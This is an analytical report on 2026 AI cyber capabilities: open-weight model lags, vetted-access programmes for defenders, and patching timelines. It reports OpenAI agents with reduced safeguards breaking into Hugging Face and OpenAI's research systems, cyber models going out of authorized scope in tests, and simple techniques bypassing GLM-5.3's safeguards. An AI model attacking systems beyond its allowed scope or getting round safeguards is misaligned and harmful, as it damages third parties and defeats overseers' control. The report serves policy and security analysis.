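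CAISI used a method from exam design that treats models as students and tasks as questions. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)), so it succeeds half the time when the two are equal. CAISI then converted the abilities into points, with every 200 points tripling the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. A lag of "eight months" can therefore correspond to a large difference in what two models can do. DeepSeek's model scored close to GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, which makes DeepSeek's model a plausible example of what OpenAI meant by "mid-tier".

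AISI tested only hacking, in two ways. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack simulated company networks. One of these, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the short tasks but almost seven on the networks. AISI considered the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also couldn't tell whether the model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it was bad at following a long plan.

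AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. AISI official Andrew Strait had put the gap at five to seven months in June, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

Another method compares models by how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks they can complete. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, which summarises such a study, puts GLM-5, an earlier model from Z.ai, 5.7 months behind the best closed model. The length of task that the best models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, which implies that GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model could.

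### Did open-weight models keep up after April?

In July there was good reason to doubt the lag would stay this short. In April, AISI had recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match them. On ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% and Mythos Preview at 57%.

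Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released later that month, did not close the gap either. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results from the same exploit-writing test, in which a model tries to run arbitrary code on the target. The most capable models succeeded on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 succeeded on none. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models.

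But Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. Averages can understate the danger, because an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt has a 10% chance of working, there is about a 65% chance that at least one of the next ten will. Retrying can also be cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model made less progress. Repeated attempts are riskier on real networks than in The Last Ones, which has no defenders and does not penalise a model for setting off alarms.

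Open-weight models then caught up with the April models. Mantell and Stewart put GLM-5.3 at 160 on Epoch's index, just below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. They cautioned that some scores come from only a few tests. In December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security, although neither completed the hardest. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while open-weight models had become more capable.

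OpenAI's premise about diffusion has therefore held up well. The measurements also look more consistent when they use the same starting point. Epoch's six to seven months is the age, in October, of the closed models that GLM-5.3 resembled. The lag was only four or five months if counted from GLM-5.3's release in August, as AISI would have counted it. Epoch's figure is arguably more useful to a defender, because it shows how far behind the best model an attacker could download that day was. It grows every month until a better open-weight model comes out, and then drops.

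### From open-weight models to attackers

The AI that attackers use could lag behind the best models by more or less time than open-weight models do.

Attackers who bypass a closed model's safeguards, or use someone else's account, don't have to wait for an open-weight model. Most of the hackers in Anthropic's threat reports were using Claude. For these attackers, the developer's monitoring matters more than how many months pass before a comparable open-weight model is released.

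Someone who downloads a capable model still needs computing power, tools for the model to use and a way to reach their targets before they become a capable attacker, and all of these take time and money. Z.ai also gave defenders a short head start with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company released the weights only after vetted security partners had spent two weeks evaluating the model's safety.

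The lead also depends on when defenders get the better model. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview from April, but most organisations could not. A water utility that still had no access to any frontier cyber model when GLM-5.3's weights came out never had a lead over attackers. It could benefit only from patches that better-equipped defenders had produced for the software it runs.

### The Hugging Face incident

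In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI identified its models as the cause five days later. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the agents were in an evaluation for which OpenAI had intentionally reduced their safeguards. The agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released.

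The Hugging Face break-in is stronger evidence of capability than any result from the simulated networks, because Hugging Face is a real business with its own security staff and had not built its systems as test targets. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the agents had also got into OpenAI's research systems, and that the company had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. One incident can't show how often such an attack would succeed, but it does show that the test results were not just due to artificially easy targets.

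The incident is not evidence that malicious actors use AI this way, so it doesn't support the claim about the five uses. No criminal or spy was involved, and at least one of the models was unavailable to anyone outside OpenAI.

Brockman used it as a forecast instead, calling it a "peek" at how the abilities of a typical attacker would develop in the coming months. A closed model with reduced safeguards is a reasonable preview of an open-weight model, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model comparable to the best released model of July 2026 would appear between November 2026 and February 2027. One comparable to OpenAI's unreleased model would probably take longer. His word "typical" is harder to defend, because a typical attacker may lack the computing power or expertise to run such a system, even with a good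 enough model.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Hugging Face had also fended off the attack with the help of open-weight models that were behind the frontier, though it took real effort. Willison thought the incident was the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models was making software harder to secure.

### The "defender's window"

The term for the defenders' lead comes from Brockman's post, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* dates to 17 August. He wrote that several companies had released open-weight models with cyber skills only a few months behind the frontier, which agrees with the measurements. He expected the next such model, due at the end of August, to make the threat significantly worse.

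AISI had already written in July that the gap gives defenders "preparation time" before others can use today's frontier skills without the same safeguards. AISI limited this claim to defenders with access to the best closed models, which is easy to forget when people talk about a window for defenders in general.

In his own example, Brockman asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, to check his personal website. In about 15 minutes it found 13 problems, such as a setting that would have let someone forge emails from him, and it fixed them over the following hour. He thought many of them probably weren't exploitable on their own. A personal website is also much easier to repair than a hospital's network, where a change can interrupt patient care. But the example supports the view that many defenders could get a lot done with a model they can already buy.

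Later in August, OpenAI wrote in its open letter that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". It expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread and sophisticated in the coming months. Anthropic also signed the letter, so the two companies publicly agreed that time was short, though they may still have disagreed about who should have access to which models. OpenAI repeated the argument in October in a policy blueprint, *Empowering cyber defenders*.

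OpenAI's *The Defense Factory*, a web page about how the company finds and fixes its own vulnerabilities, uses a chart to illustrate the period when defenders have better AI than attackers. The chart has lines for the capability of frontier models, defenders and open-weight models, but no dates or quantities, so it doesn't measure the gap or predict when it will end. The heading above it, "The defender's window is closing", is more definite.

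If open-weight models stay about five months behind, defenders with frontier models will always be about five months ahead, so AISI's measurements don't quite support the heading's suggestion that this lead will end. But the time to fix any particular flaw does run out. If a frontier model can find an old flaw in a hospital's software in June, defenders have until about November to find and patch it before an open-weight model can find it too. Companies have accumulated many such flaws over decades, and Brockman's main point was that they should fix them before attackers can use AI to find them. Their time to do that is "limited" even if the lag never shrinks.

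Whether a lead is long enough also depends on how quickly defenders work. If a frontier model finds a flaw on its first day and the patch takes six months to reach users, a five-month lead is not enough.

On the same page, OpenAI said defenders have a second advantage because they can let their agents read their own source code. This advantage would last even if open-weight models caught up completely, since an attacker usually has to probe a private system from outside. It doesn't help with open-source software, which anyone can read.

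### What happened when attackers could get a Mythos-level model

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published on Anthropic's website, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". They found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in making that comparison because it competes with Z.ai, but it also acknowledged that GLM-5.3 could help defenders.

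A month later, Epoch AI published independent evidence in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). The paper tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet sent to users. The model had up to 48 hours to work out what each fix was for and build an attack. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing each. A person could have had files stolen from their computer just by visiting the attacker's web page.

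The price is a little misleading because the team spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, including experiments and a realistic test environment. The attacks on the newest versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched on 27 October after the team reported it. But a model four or five months behind the frontier had done work that used to take considerable time and expertise, and no provider's safeguards stopped it.

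Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the team spent around $100,000 on those as well. So with GLM-5.3, defenders had apparently lost their lead on this kind of attack against Firefox while keeping it against Chrome. Ament and colleagues warned against relying on the Chrome result, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They mentioned Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November.

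In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert (2026) doubted that the end of defenders' lead would be a disaster. Earlier in October, he had argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that there was little public evidence of much change more than a month after its release. He thought that even if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden break.

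He became less confident after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures later that month, including the ones in PHP. On 30 October he wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive changes that software companies now faced. He pointed out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. The Firefox attack, for example, works only if the attacker can get people to visit the malicious page.

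The disclosures are inconclusive, because defenders were also using AI to look for flaws, and a flaw that someone reports and patches can be a sign that defence is working. Lbath and colleagues found that the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably shifted in 2026, which fits Lambert's original view better than his later worries. But GLM-5.3's weights had been available for only about four months of that year, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's for less than two.

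## Does the threat justify broad access for defenders?

In 2026 open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four to eight months, so withholding a frontier model from the public delays attackers by months rather than years. By April, OpenAI and Anthropic both expected the delay to be short. They disagreed about who should have the models in the meantime, and much of that disagreement is about how well a developer can tell a defender from an attacker.

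### The argument for broad access

OpenAI did not set out its case as a formal argument, but the plan states or assumes each of these premises:

1. Attackers already use AI.
2. They can do real harm without frontier models.
3. What only frontier models can do today, widely available models will soon do too.
4. The defenders who matter are too many and too varied for a short list of partners.
5. Vetting and monitoring can keep attackers out, or catch them quickly.
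6. Defenders will turn access into protection faster than anyone who misuses it can do harm.

OpenAI concluded that many vetted defenders should get access quickly, under conditions that become stricter as the models become more powerful or refuse less.

Investigators have since confirmed that attackers use AI, and advanced cyber skills have spread quickly, as OpenAI expected. This shows that restricting frontier models won't keep AI away from attackers for long, but not that thousands of defenders should have the models now. That also depends on how well vetting works. Attackers already use AI, weaker models are often enough for them, and defenders are numerous, but all of this would still be true if vetting let in every criminal who applied and gave attackers frontier abilities months early.

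The premise that attackers can manage with mid-tier models supports OpenAI's approach in one way. A criminal who sneaks into the programme gains almost nothing for easy tasks such as phishing, but could gain a lot for hard ones such as browser exploits. The damage from a vetting mistake therefore depends heavily on which model the criminal gets, which is probably the best reason for having tiers.

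OpenAI addressed whether access would help defenders more than people who misused it only by writing that it was "confident" AI can shift the balance toward defence. Most of the evidence on how quickly defenders use access to produce fixes came later.

### What "broad" means

In the plan, OpenAI rejected both unrestricted release and a system that confines frontier cyber capabilities to a few selected organisations. "Broad" refers to the number and variety of defenders: government agencies, infrastructure operators, banks, software makers, cloud companies, security firms and local governments. It does not mean they all get the same model. OpenAI wrote that vetting, security commitments, monitoring and limits on use should become stricter as a model becomes more powerful or permissive.

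"Access" is also a broad term here. It covers a bank's security team that uses a permissive model directly, a programmer who gets fewer refusals when checking their own code, and a rural hospital whose security contractor uses a model on its behalf, even if nobody at the hospital ever types a prompt.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the April announcements as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI explained on 14 April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear, objective criteria and planned to automate the checks over time. This would make access less arbitrary, but OpenAI would still be deciding centrally who gets in, because it would write the criteria.

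### How Trusted Access for Cyber works

Individuals who want access must first prove who they are. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, this includes a government ID check and a "know-your-customer" check, like the one a bank does when someone opens an account. Approved users then get fewer refusals when doing security work.

In May 2026 OpenAI offered three levels of access for different work: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with TAC, and GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August it reorganised the vetted levels into two tiers of a programme called Daybreak. The table uses the August names. Its last column gives the share of requests for advanced cyber work, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login, that the model completed in OpenAI's own test (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

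| Level from August 2026 | Model | Intended use | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-5.6 Sol with all safeguards | General use | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without the extra screening of cyber requests | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Vulnerability research, testing exploits, simulated attacks | 95.0% |

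OpenAI recommended Blue as the starting point for most defenders, but on these advanced requests it was almost the same as the public model. Blue could still be useful for the everyday defensive work it is meant for, which the test left out and where the extra screening often blocked legitimate requests. But the results show that most of the defenders to whom OpenAI promised broad access would not get a model that readily writes attacks.

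OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what each level of access allowed in May. A user asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, or offered safer help such as a tool to check whether a website was running an affected version. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. When the user asked for a test against a live website, GPT-5.5 with TAC declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to do it.

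Users with more access take on more obligations. In the plan, OpenAI listed legal attestations, which are formal statements users can be held to, such as that they have permission to test a system. It also listed basic security commitments and the reporting of abuse. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on stronger account protection, while organisations could instead attest that their staff signed in with a phishing-resistant method. From 1 September, individuals needed a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device, which a fake website can't capture. Individuals without one can still use ChatGPT, but only with standard access.

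OpenAI continues to watch for misuse after approving access. Automated classifiers screen activity as it happens, and the company later compares suspicious activity with intelligence about known attackers, which may reveal a hostile user or a hijacked account. If it finds abuse, it can block more requests, cut the user's quota, make the user log in again, move the account to a lower tier or remove access.

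A small water utility may not have anyone who can operate such a model. OpenAI planned to reach organisations like this through intermediaries, including companies that manage security for others and programmes supported by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. At first, approved companies mostly used the models on systems they owned or had permission to test. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* reported in June that a new partner programme would let security vendors use GPT-5.5 with TAC in the products and services they sell.

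Customers of these vendors don't get access to the model. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), access stays with the approved partner, which agrees on the limits of each job with the customer and reviews the findings. OpenAI therefore has far fewer users to vet, but it has to rely on the partners to supervise the work.

TechInformed warned that this moves more of the oversight risk to the intermediaries. It cited a report by the security company Guardz in which 26% of detections were abuse of the remote-management tools that such firms use to look after clients' computers. The figure shows that attackers favor these tools, but it doesn't show that they often break into the firms. But an attacker who took over a managed security provider could reach its clients' networks, and now perhaps a permissive model.

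### How many defenders have access

In April, OpenAI set a goal of enrolling thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Neither of its two August announcements about the expanded programme gave the total enrolled.

Most of the organizations OpenAI publicly named are large companies. Of the 17 it listed on 16 April, eight were banks or other financial firms, and the rest were technology and security companies. None was a hospital, a water utility or a local government. That was partly deliberate, since OpenAI's plan was to prioritize companies that protect many others and to start with finance among the key sectors. In August it named 16 security and consulting companies as partners that could extend the benefits to their customers.

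On 3 September, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships to help protect essential services. It had previously committed $10 million in credits for defenders. Much of the new commitment may be discounts on OpenAI's own products, so it could cost the company well below $1 billion.

Anthropic's numbers are smaller but more definite. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), Project Glasswing started with about 50 participants and added 150 in June, including organisations in power, water, healthcare and communications. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access.

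These figures can't be compared directly with OpenAI's goal. Microsoft counts as one Glasswing participant however many of its engineers use the model, while each independent researcher in TAC counts as one individual. Two hundred large organisations could therefore have more people using a model than a programme with several thousand individual members. The two programmes probably differ more in the variety of their users than in the number, because an independent researcher could apply to TAC but had no obvious way into Glasswing.

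### Anthropic's case for a short list

Anthropic started from much the same view of the threat. Fortune (2026) quoted the company as warning in April that capabilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, perhaps to people not committed to using them safely. Anthropic concluded that the most important software needed fixing first.

In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, Anthropic said it had decided against general release because of a large increase in capabilities. In June, the company wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need very strong safeguards against misuse, which neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had. The safeguards would also have to be precise, because blocking every request about exploits would block defenders too.

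OpenAI was more optimistic than Anthropic about how well safeguards would hold. In the 14 April announcement, it wrote that its existing safeguards reduced cyber risk enough to deploy its current models broadly, and that versions of those safeguards should be sufficient for more powerful models. About nine days later it released GPT-5.5, which scored almost as high as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. So within about three weeks of Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview, the public could use a model of roughly similar ability, although its safeguards made it refuse much of the work Glasswing's partners were doing.

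They also chose their users differently. Anthropic estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. If a browser maker finds and fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, including staff at a hospital outside Project Glasswing. A few hundred well-chosen organisations could protect most of the world's computers this way, which is a serious objection to the premise that a short list can't cover the defenders who matter.

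But this works only for flaws in widely shared software. It doesn't help a hospital that has connected an old scanner to the internet, or one whose administrator has lost a password. Identity weaknesses were behind most of the incidents Sophos investigated in 2025, and a browser update would not have prevented most of those. Someone has to look at the hospital's own systems to find such problems, and there are far too many hospitals for a short list. OpenAI's premise about numbers is therefore stronger for protecting individual organisations than for fixing the software they share.

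Attackers' existing use of AI can be a reason to keep the best model away from them or to give it to their targets, so it favours neither company's approach. Both companies offered their models to some defenders. Someone who accepts the five-use claim in full still has to decide how dangerous the strongest models are, how well vetting works, and how much a few hundred partners can protect. The judgement about danger matters most for a model like Mythos Preview, because a mistake with a weaker model gives attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

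By June Anthropic was already planning to let many more organisations use models of this class for specific defensive tasks. The three-tier programme it opened in October went further, and it too relies on vetting applicants. This suggests that the disagreement in April was more about timing than about whether vetting could ever work.

### Can vetting tell defenders from attackers?

OpenAI acknowledged when it launched TAC in February that defenders and attackers can make identical requests. Vetting bases access on who is asking rather than on what they request, and identity is often easier to assess.

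But a confirmed identity doesn't show who owns the system a person wants to test. A qualified researcher with a valid passport can still attack a former employer. OpenAI acknowledged this in May, writing that wider access would require more confidence about which systems people were targeting and whether they had permission. Its example of the live website illustrates the problem, because someone testing their own company's site and someone attacking a competitor's could send GPT-5.5-Cyber the same prompt.

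Vetted users can also make more sensitive requests than before. In May, OpenAI said that TAC's safeguards would continue to block credential theft. In August, it advertised GPT-5.6-Cyber with a request for a program that bypasses a Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome cookies, which can give whoever holds them access to the owner's accounts. The model complied, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused. Professional testers need such programs to imitate theft, but people who write password-stealing malware need them too. For requests like this, OpenAI relies almost entirely on approving the right people and noticing misuse.

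Larger programmes also leave more room for mistakes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that vetting wrongly approves one attacker for every 1,000 accounts. With 50 accounts, the chance of having let in at least one attacker is about 5%. With 5,000 accounts it is more than 99%, and about five attackers will have got in on average. A programme for thousands of people should therefore assume that some of its users are hostile, and its safety depends on how much they can do before someone notices. (A short list of companies has a milder version of the same problem, because a single company may let hundreds of employees use the model.)

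Attackers may also use accounts that belong to honest people. Hardware passkeys protect well against stolen passwords, but not against an employee who turns on the company or malware that takes over a session after login. North Korean operatives who get jobs under false names could reach a permissive model through an employer that OpenAI had vetted properly. At least one criminal has already attacked AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model.

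Monitoring, which is supposed to catch what vetting misses, is weaker in some places than others. In April, OpenAI warned that permissive models might come with limits on "zero data retention", under which the provider keeps no record of a customer's requests. It was particularly concerned about access through other companies' platforms, where it can see less. Four months later, the Daybreak models became available on Amazon's cloud. According to HKU SPACE's *Accelerate cyber defense with OpenAI and AWS* (2026), which reproduces Amazon's announcement, customers there don't have to share their data with OpenAI. Amazon keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days and checks it automatically, and customers may request zero data retention.

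There are good reasons for such an arrangement. A bank may not want to send a list of its unpatched flaws to an AI company, and Amazon's automated checks can still detect some abuse. But investigators identified several of the hacking groups in earlier threat reports by tracking accounts over weeks or months, which would have been hard if the provider had kept no records. Amazon did not say how often it grants such requests.

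Vetting also can't prevent a model from doing harm while it works for an honest user, as the Hugging Face break-in showed in July. In August, OpenAI admitted that running models with reduced safeguards adds risks of both misuse and misalignment, where a model does something its user did not intend.

OpenAI later measured the problem by giving models a hard task alongside services that were easy to attack but off limits. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber went out of bounds in 5.51% of runs when it had no deployment safety instructions. Vetted customers had been using this model since August. The test was designed to elicit this behavior, so the rate should be lower in ordinary work, but checking users' identities would not reduce it.

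### Who is left out

A vetting system can also fail by turning away people who should have access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that frontier models were refusing many defenders' requests at high rates, and those who can't pass vetting will continue to face these refusals. Mitchell's *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also restricting access for higher-risk organisations and jurisdictions. OpenAI said in the plan that it would work with "trusted democratic allies", and by June it had partnerships with countries including Australia, Germany, Japan and Poland, and with EU institutions.

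It would be odd for OpenAI to give its most permissive model to a hostile government. But a hospital in a country that OpenAI considers high-risk may run the same software as a hospital in Germany and face the same criminals. Excluding that hospital does little to stop attackers if they can get models from other sources. Excluding defenders does the most harm if OpenAI is right that attackers don't need its models.

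Leaving out people who maintain open-source software is harder to justify, because companies everywhere depend on their work. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argued that vetted access mainly protects companies that can afford the compliance contracts, while independent maintainers face a stream of flaws found by other people's AI. O’Shei still thought restricted access was practical and welcomed the head start it gives, but objected that checking customers' identities doesn't make the software itself any safer.

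OpenAI said in April that its free security scanning had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects. In May it offered selected maintainers of critical projects credits and conditional access to its tool for finding and fixing flaws. It also helped fund Patch the Planet, which helps maintainers deal with the flaws that AI finds. Anthropic said in June that it would prioritize maintainers of critical open-source software when it expanded Glasswing. But both companies offered the most to important projects, and a flaw in an obscure component can still end up in thousands of products.

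The power to withdraw access, which OpenAI presented as a safeguard, does protect against attackers, but defenders can also lose access through no fault of their own. In 2026, some of Anthropic's customers temporarily lost Claude Mythos 5. Announcements listed on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page include an apology for the disruption, the return of access for a set of US organisations after the government approved it, and the lifting of export controls. The government's role suggests that the number of Mythos users is not purely Anthropic's choice. A security team that builds its daily work around one restricted model needs a plan for losing access to it.

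### OpenAI's commercial interest

OpenAI wants to sell security tools to large companies. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reported that the company sees this market as an important way to increase its business sales and had hired a chief revenue officer from the cybersecurity software industry. Gartner, a market research company, expected worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity to reach $51.3 billion in 2026, up from $25.9 billion in 2025. A policy that gives thousands of organisations access to OpenAI's models could also bring the company new customers.

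This doesn't make the argument wrong. Smoke alarm makers profit when people worry about fires, and people should still install smoke alarms. Anthropic had interests too, since announcing that a model is too powerful to release is good publicity, and Glasswing's partners are the kind of large customers any AI company would want.

OpenAI's interest matters most for the parts of its argument that outsiders can't check. Google and others have documented attackers' use of AI, and government institutes have measured how quickly open-weight models catch up, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI for either claim. They do have to rely on it for vetting. OpenAI knows how many applicants it has rejected, how many accounts it has removed for abuse and how long those accounts were active, but it published none of these figures in its August announcements. The US and British testing institutes received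 GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its abilities and safeguards. Those evaluations could show what a hostile user might get out of the model, but not how easily such a user could get an account.

Commercial pressure could also affect where OpenAI sets its limits. In August it described the higher completion rate of GPT-5.6-Cyber as a response to researchers who kept running into refusals. Their complaint was probably justified, and OpenAI should want its defensive tools to work. But OpenAI will hear much more about unnecessary refusals than about misuse, because paying customers will complain when they are refused, while the victims of a misused model may never learn that it was involved.

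### GPT-6 Cyber and the April position

On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved Daybreak Red customers. Six months earlier, Baker had criticised limiting such systems to "a very small number of approved partners", so the restricted release could look like a change of mind. The table shows how OpenAI introduced each of its four cyber models.

| Released in 2026 | Model | Who could use it at first |
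|---|---|---|
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | Vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Defenders of critical infrastructure, in a limited preview |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Approved users in Daybreak Red |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | A select group of approved Daybreak Red customers |

OpenAI had started every rollout small, including the one two weeks before it published the plan. It planned to give most users a general model with fewer refusals, and never promised to give its most permissive model to thousands of people at once. In November, it also gave more organisations and individual researchers early access to GPT-6 Astra, its general-purpose model, through Daybreak Blue.

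The reasons for caution had also grown stronger by November. OpenAI had said in May that GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, only to refuse fewer requests. But OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks. Researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. The exploits would let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it, so misuse of even one account could do a lot of damage.

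OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", the highest cyber risk level in its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to rate dangerous capabilities. It had rated GPT-5.6-Cyber one level lower, at "High". OpenAI also added a default requirement that requests through its programming interface come from approved networks, which makes a stolen login much less useful. In April, OpenAI had promised stricter conditions for stronger models, and this release appears to follow that rule.

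GPT-6 Cyber also seems less likely to attack the wrong system. Riley reported that it went out of scope in 0.07% of test runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber on the same test. When it also had safety instructions, it didn't go out of scope in any run. This reduces the risk from honest customers' agents, but it doesn't help against a dishonest customer, who can tell the model that the victim's system is in scope.

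It's less clear how much the restriction achieves. Irregular, an AI security lab that tested GPT-6 Cyber, found it broadly comparable to Astra, except on long tasks with many steps, where it did better. If that is right, OpenAI is mostly restricting access to a model that refuses fewer requests, since Astra already has much of the same ability. Someone who found a reliable way past Astra's safeguards could get most of what GPT-6 Cyber offers without applying for access. Astra's safeguards would then matter at least as much as the vetting for GPT-6 Cyber.

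The Next Web had pointed out another weakness in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber. It said the Preparedness Framework governs what a model can do but not who can use it, and OpenAI had just changed who could use its models. In November, OpenAI did release the higher-rated model more narrowly. But it still seems to use its own judgement to decide which customers get access first and when to add more.

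The other large developers have adopted similar arrangements. In September, Google offered its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first, with its cyber guardrails removed, and Anthropic opened its three tiers a week later. None of these companies offered its most permissive cyber model to everyone, but all of them accepted more defenders than Anthropic had in April.

OpenAI's release still weakens Baker's criticism of short lists. She argued that attackers will not wait, but OpenAI decided that most of its own vetted customers could. A brief wait is easier to reconcile with the plan, and OpenAI said every Daybreak Red customer would get GPT-6 Cyber within weeks. But it took nearly three months to start opening GPT-5.6-Cyber to the whole tier. At that pace, an open-weight model could be more than halfway to catching up before the last approved defender gets access.

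## Does access to better AI help defenders respond sooner?

OpenAI's case for broad access depends on vetted defenders turning better models into protection faster than anyone misusing those models can do harm. Since April, OpenAI and Anthropic have published results from their defensive programmes. AI has made flaws much quicker to find, but fixing them still depends heavily on people. Neither company has published much about whether users installed the fixes.

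### From finding a flaw to installing the patch

Suppose an email server has a vulnerability that nobody knows about. Someone has to find it, confirm that it is real and serious, write a patch and release it. Every customer then has to install the patch. The table gives hypothetical times for these steps, in days.

| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | 30 | 1 |
| Confirming it | 5 | 1 |
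| Writing the patch | 10 | 2 |
| Releasing the patch | 5 | 5 |
| Installing it | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 39 |

AI roughly halves the total time, but installation still takes 30 days. Attackers can study the patch during those 30 days, since comparing the old and new versions of a program shows what the developer fixed. With open-source software, they may be able to start before the patch is released, as Ament and colleagues did in their attacks on Firefox.

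If attackers also have AI, a customer can be exposed for longer to attacks built from patches. Suppose an attacker used to need 20 days to turn a patch into an exploit. A customer that installed the patch 30 days after its release would have been open to that attack for 10 days. If AI cuts the attacker's work to one day, the customer is open to it for 29 days. The customer still gains from getting the patch sooner, because a spy who had already found the flaw would have 41 fewer days to use it.

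The example also leaves out queues. If AI finds ten flaws a week in a project whose maintainer can fix two, the backlog grows by eight a week. After ten weeks, 80 flaws are unfixed, and a new report will wait 40 weeks unless the maintainer moves it up the list.

### Which steps AI speeds up

Finding flaws has sped up the most. Trail of Bits, a security company, runs Patch the Planet, an OpenAI-funded programme that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how GPT-5.5-Cyber took less than a day to set up a lab for fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see which ones make it fail. The company estimated that one of its experts would have needed two to three weeks, though it did not time anyone doing the job by hand.

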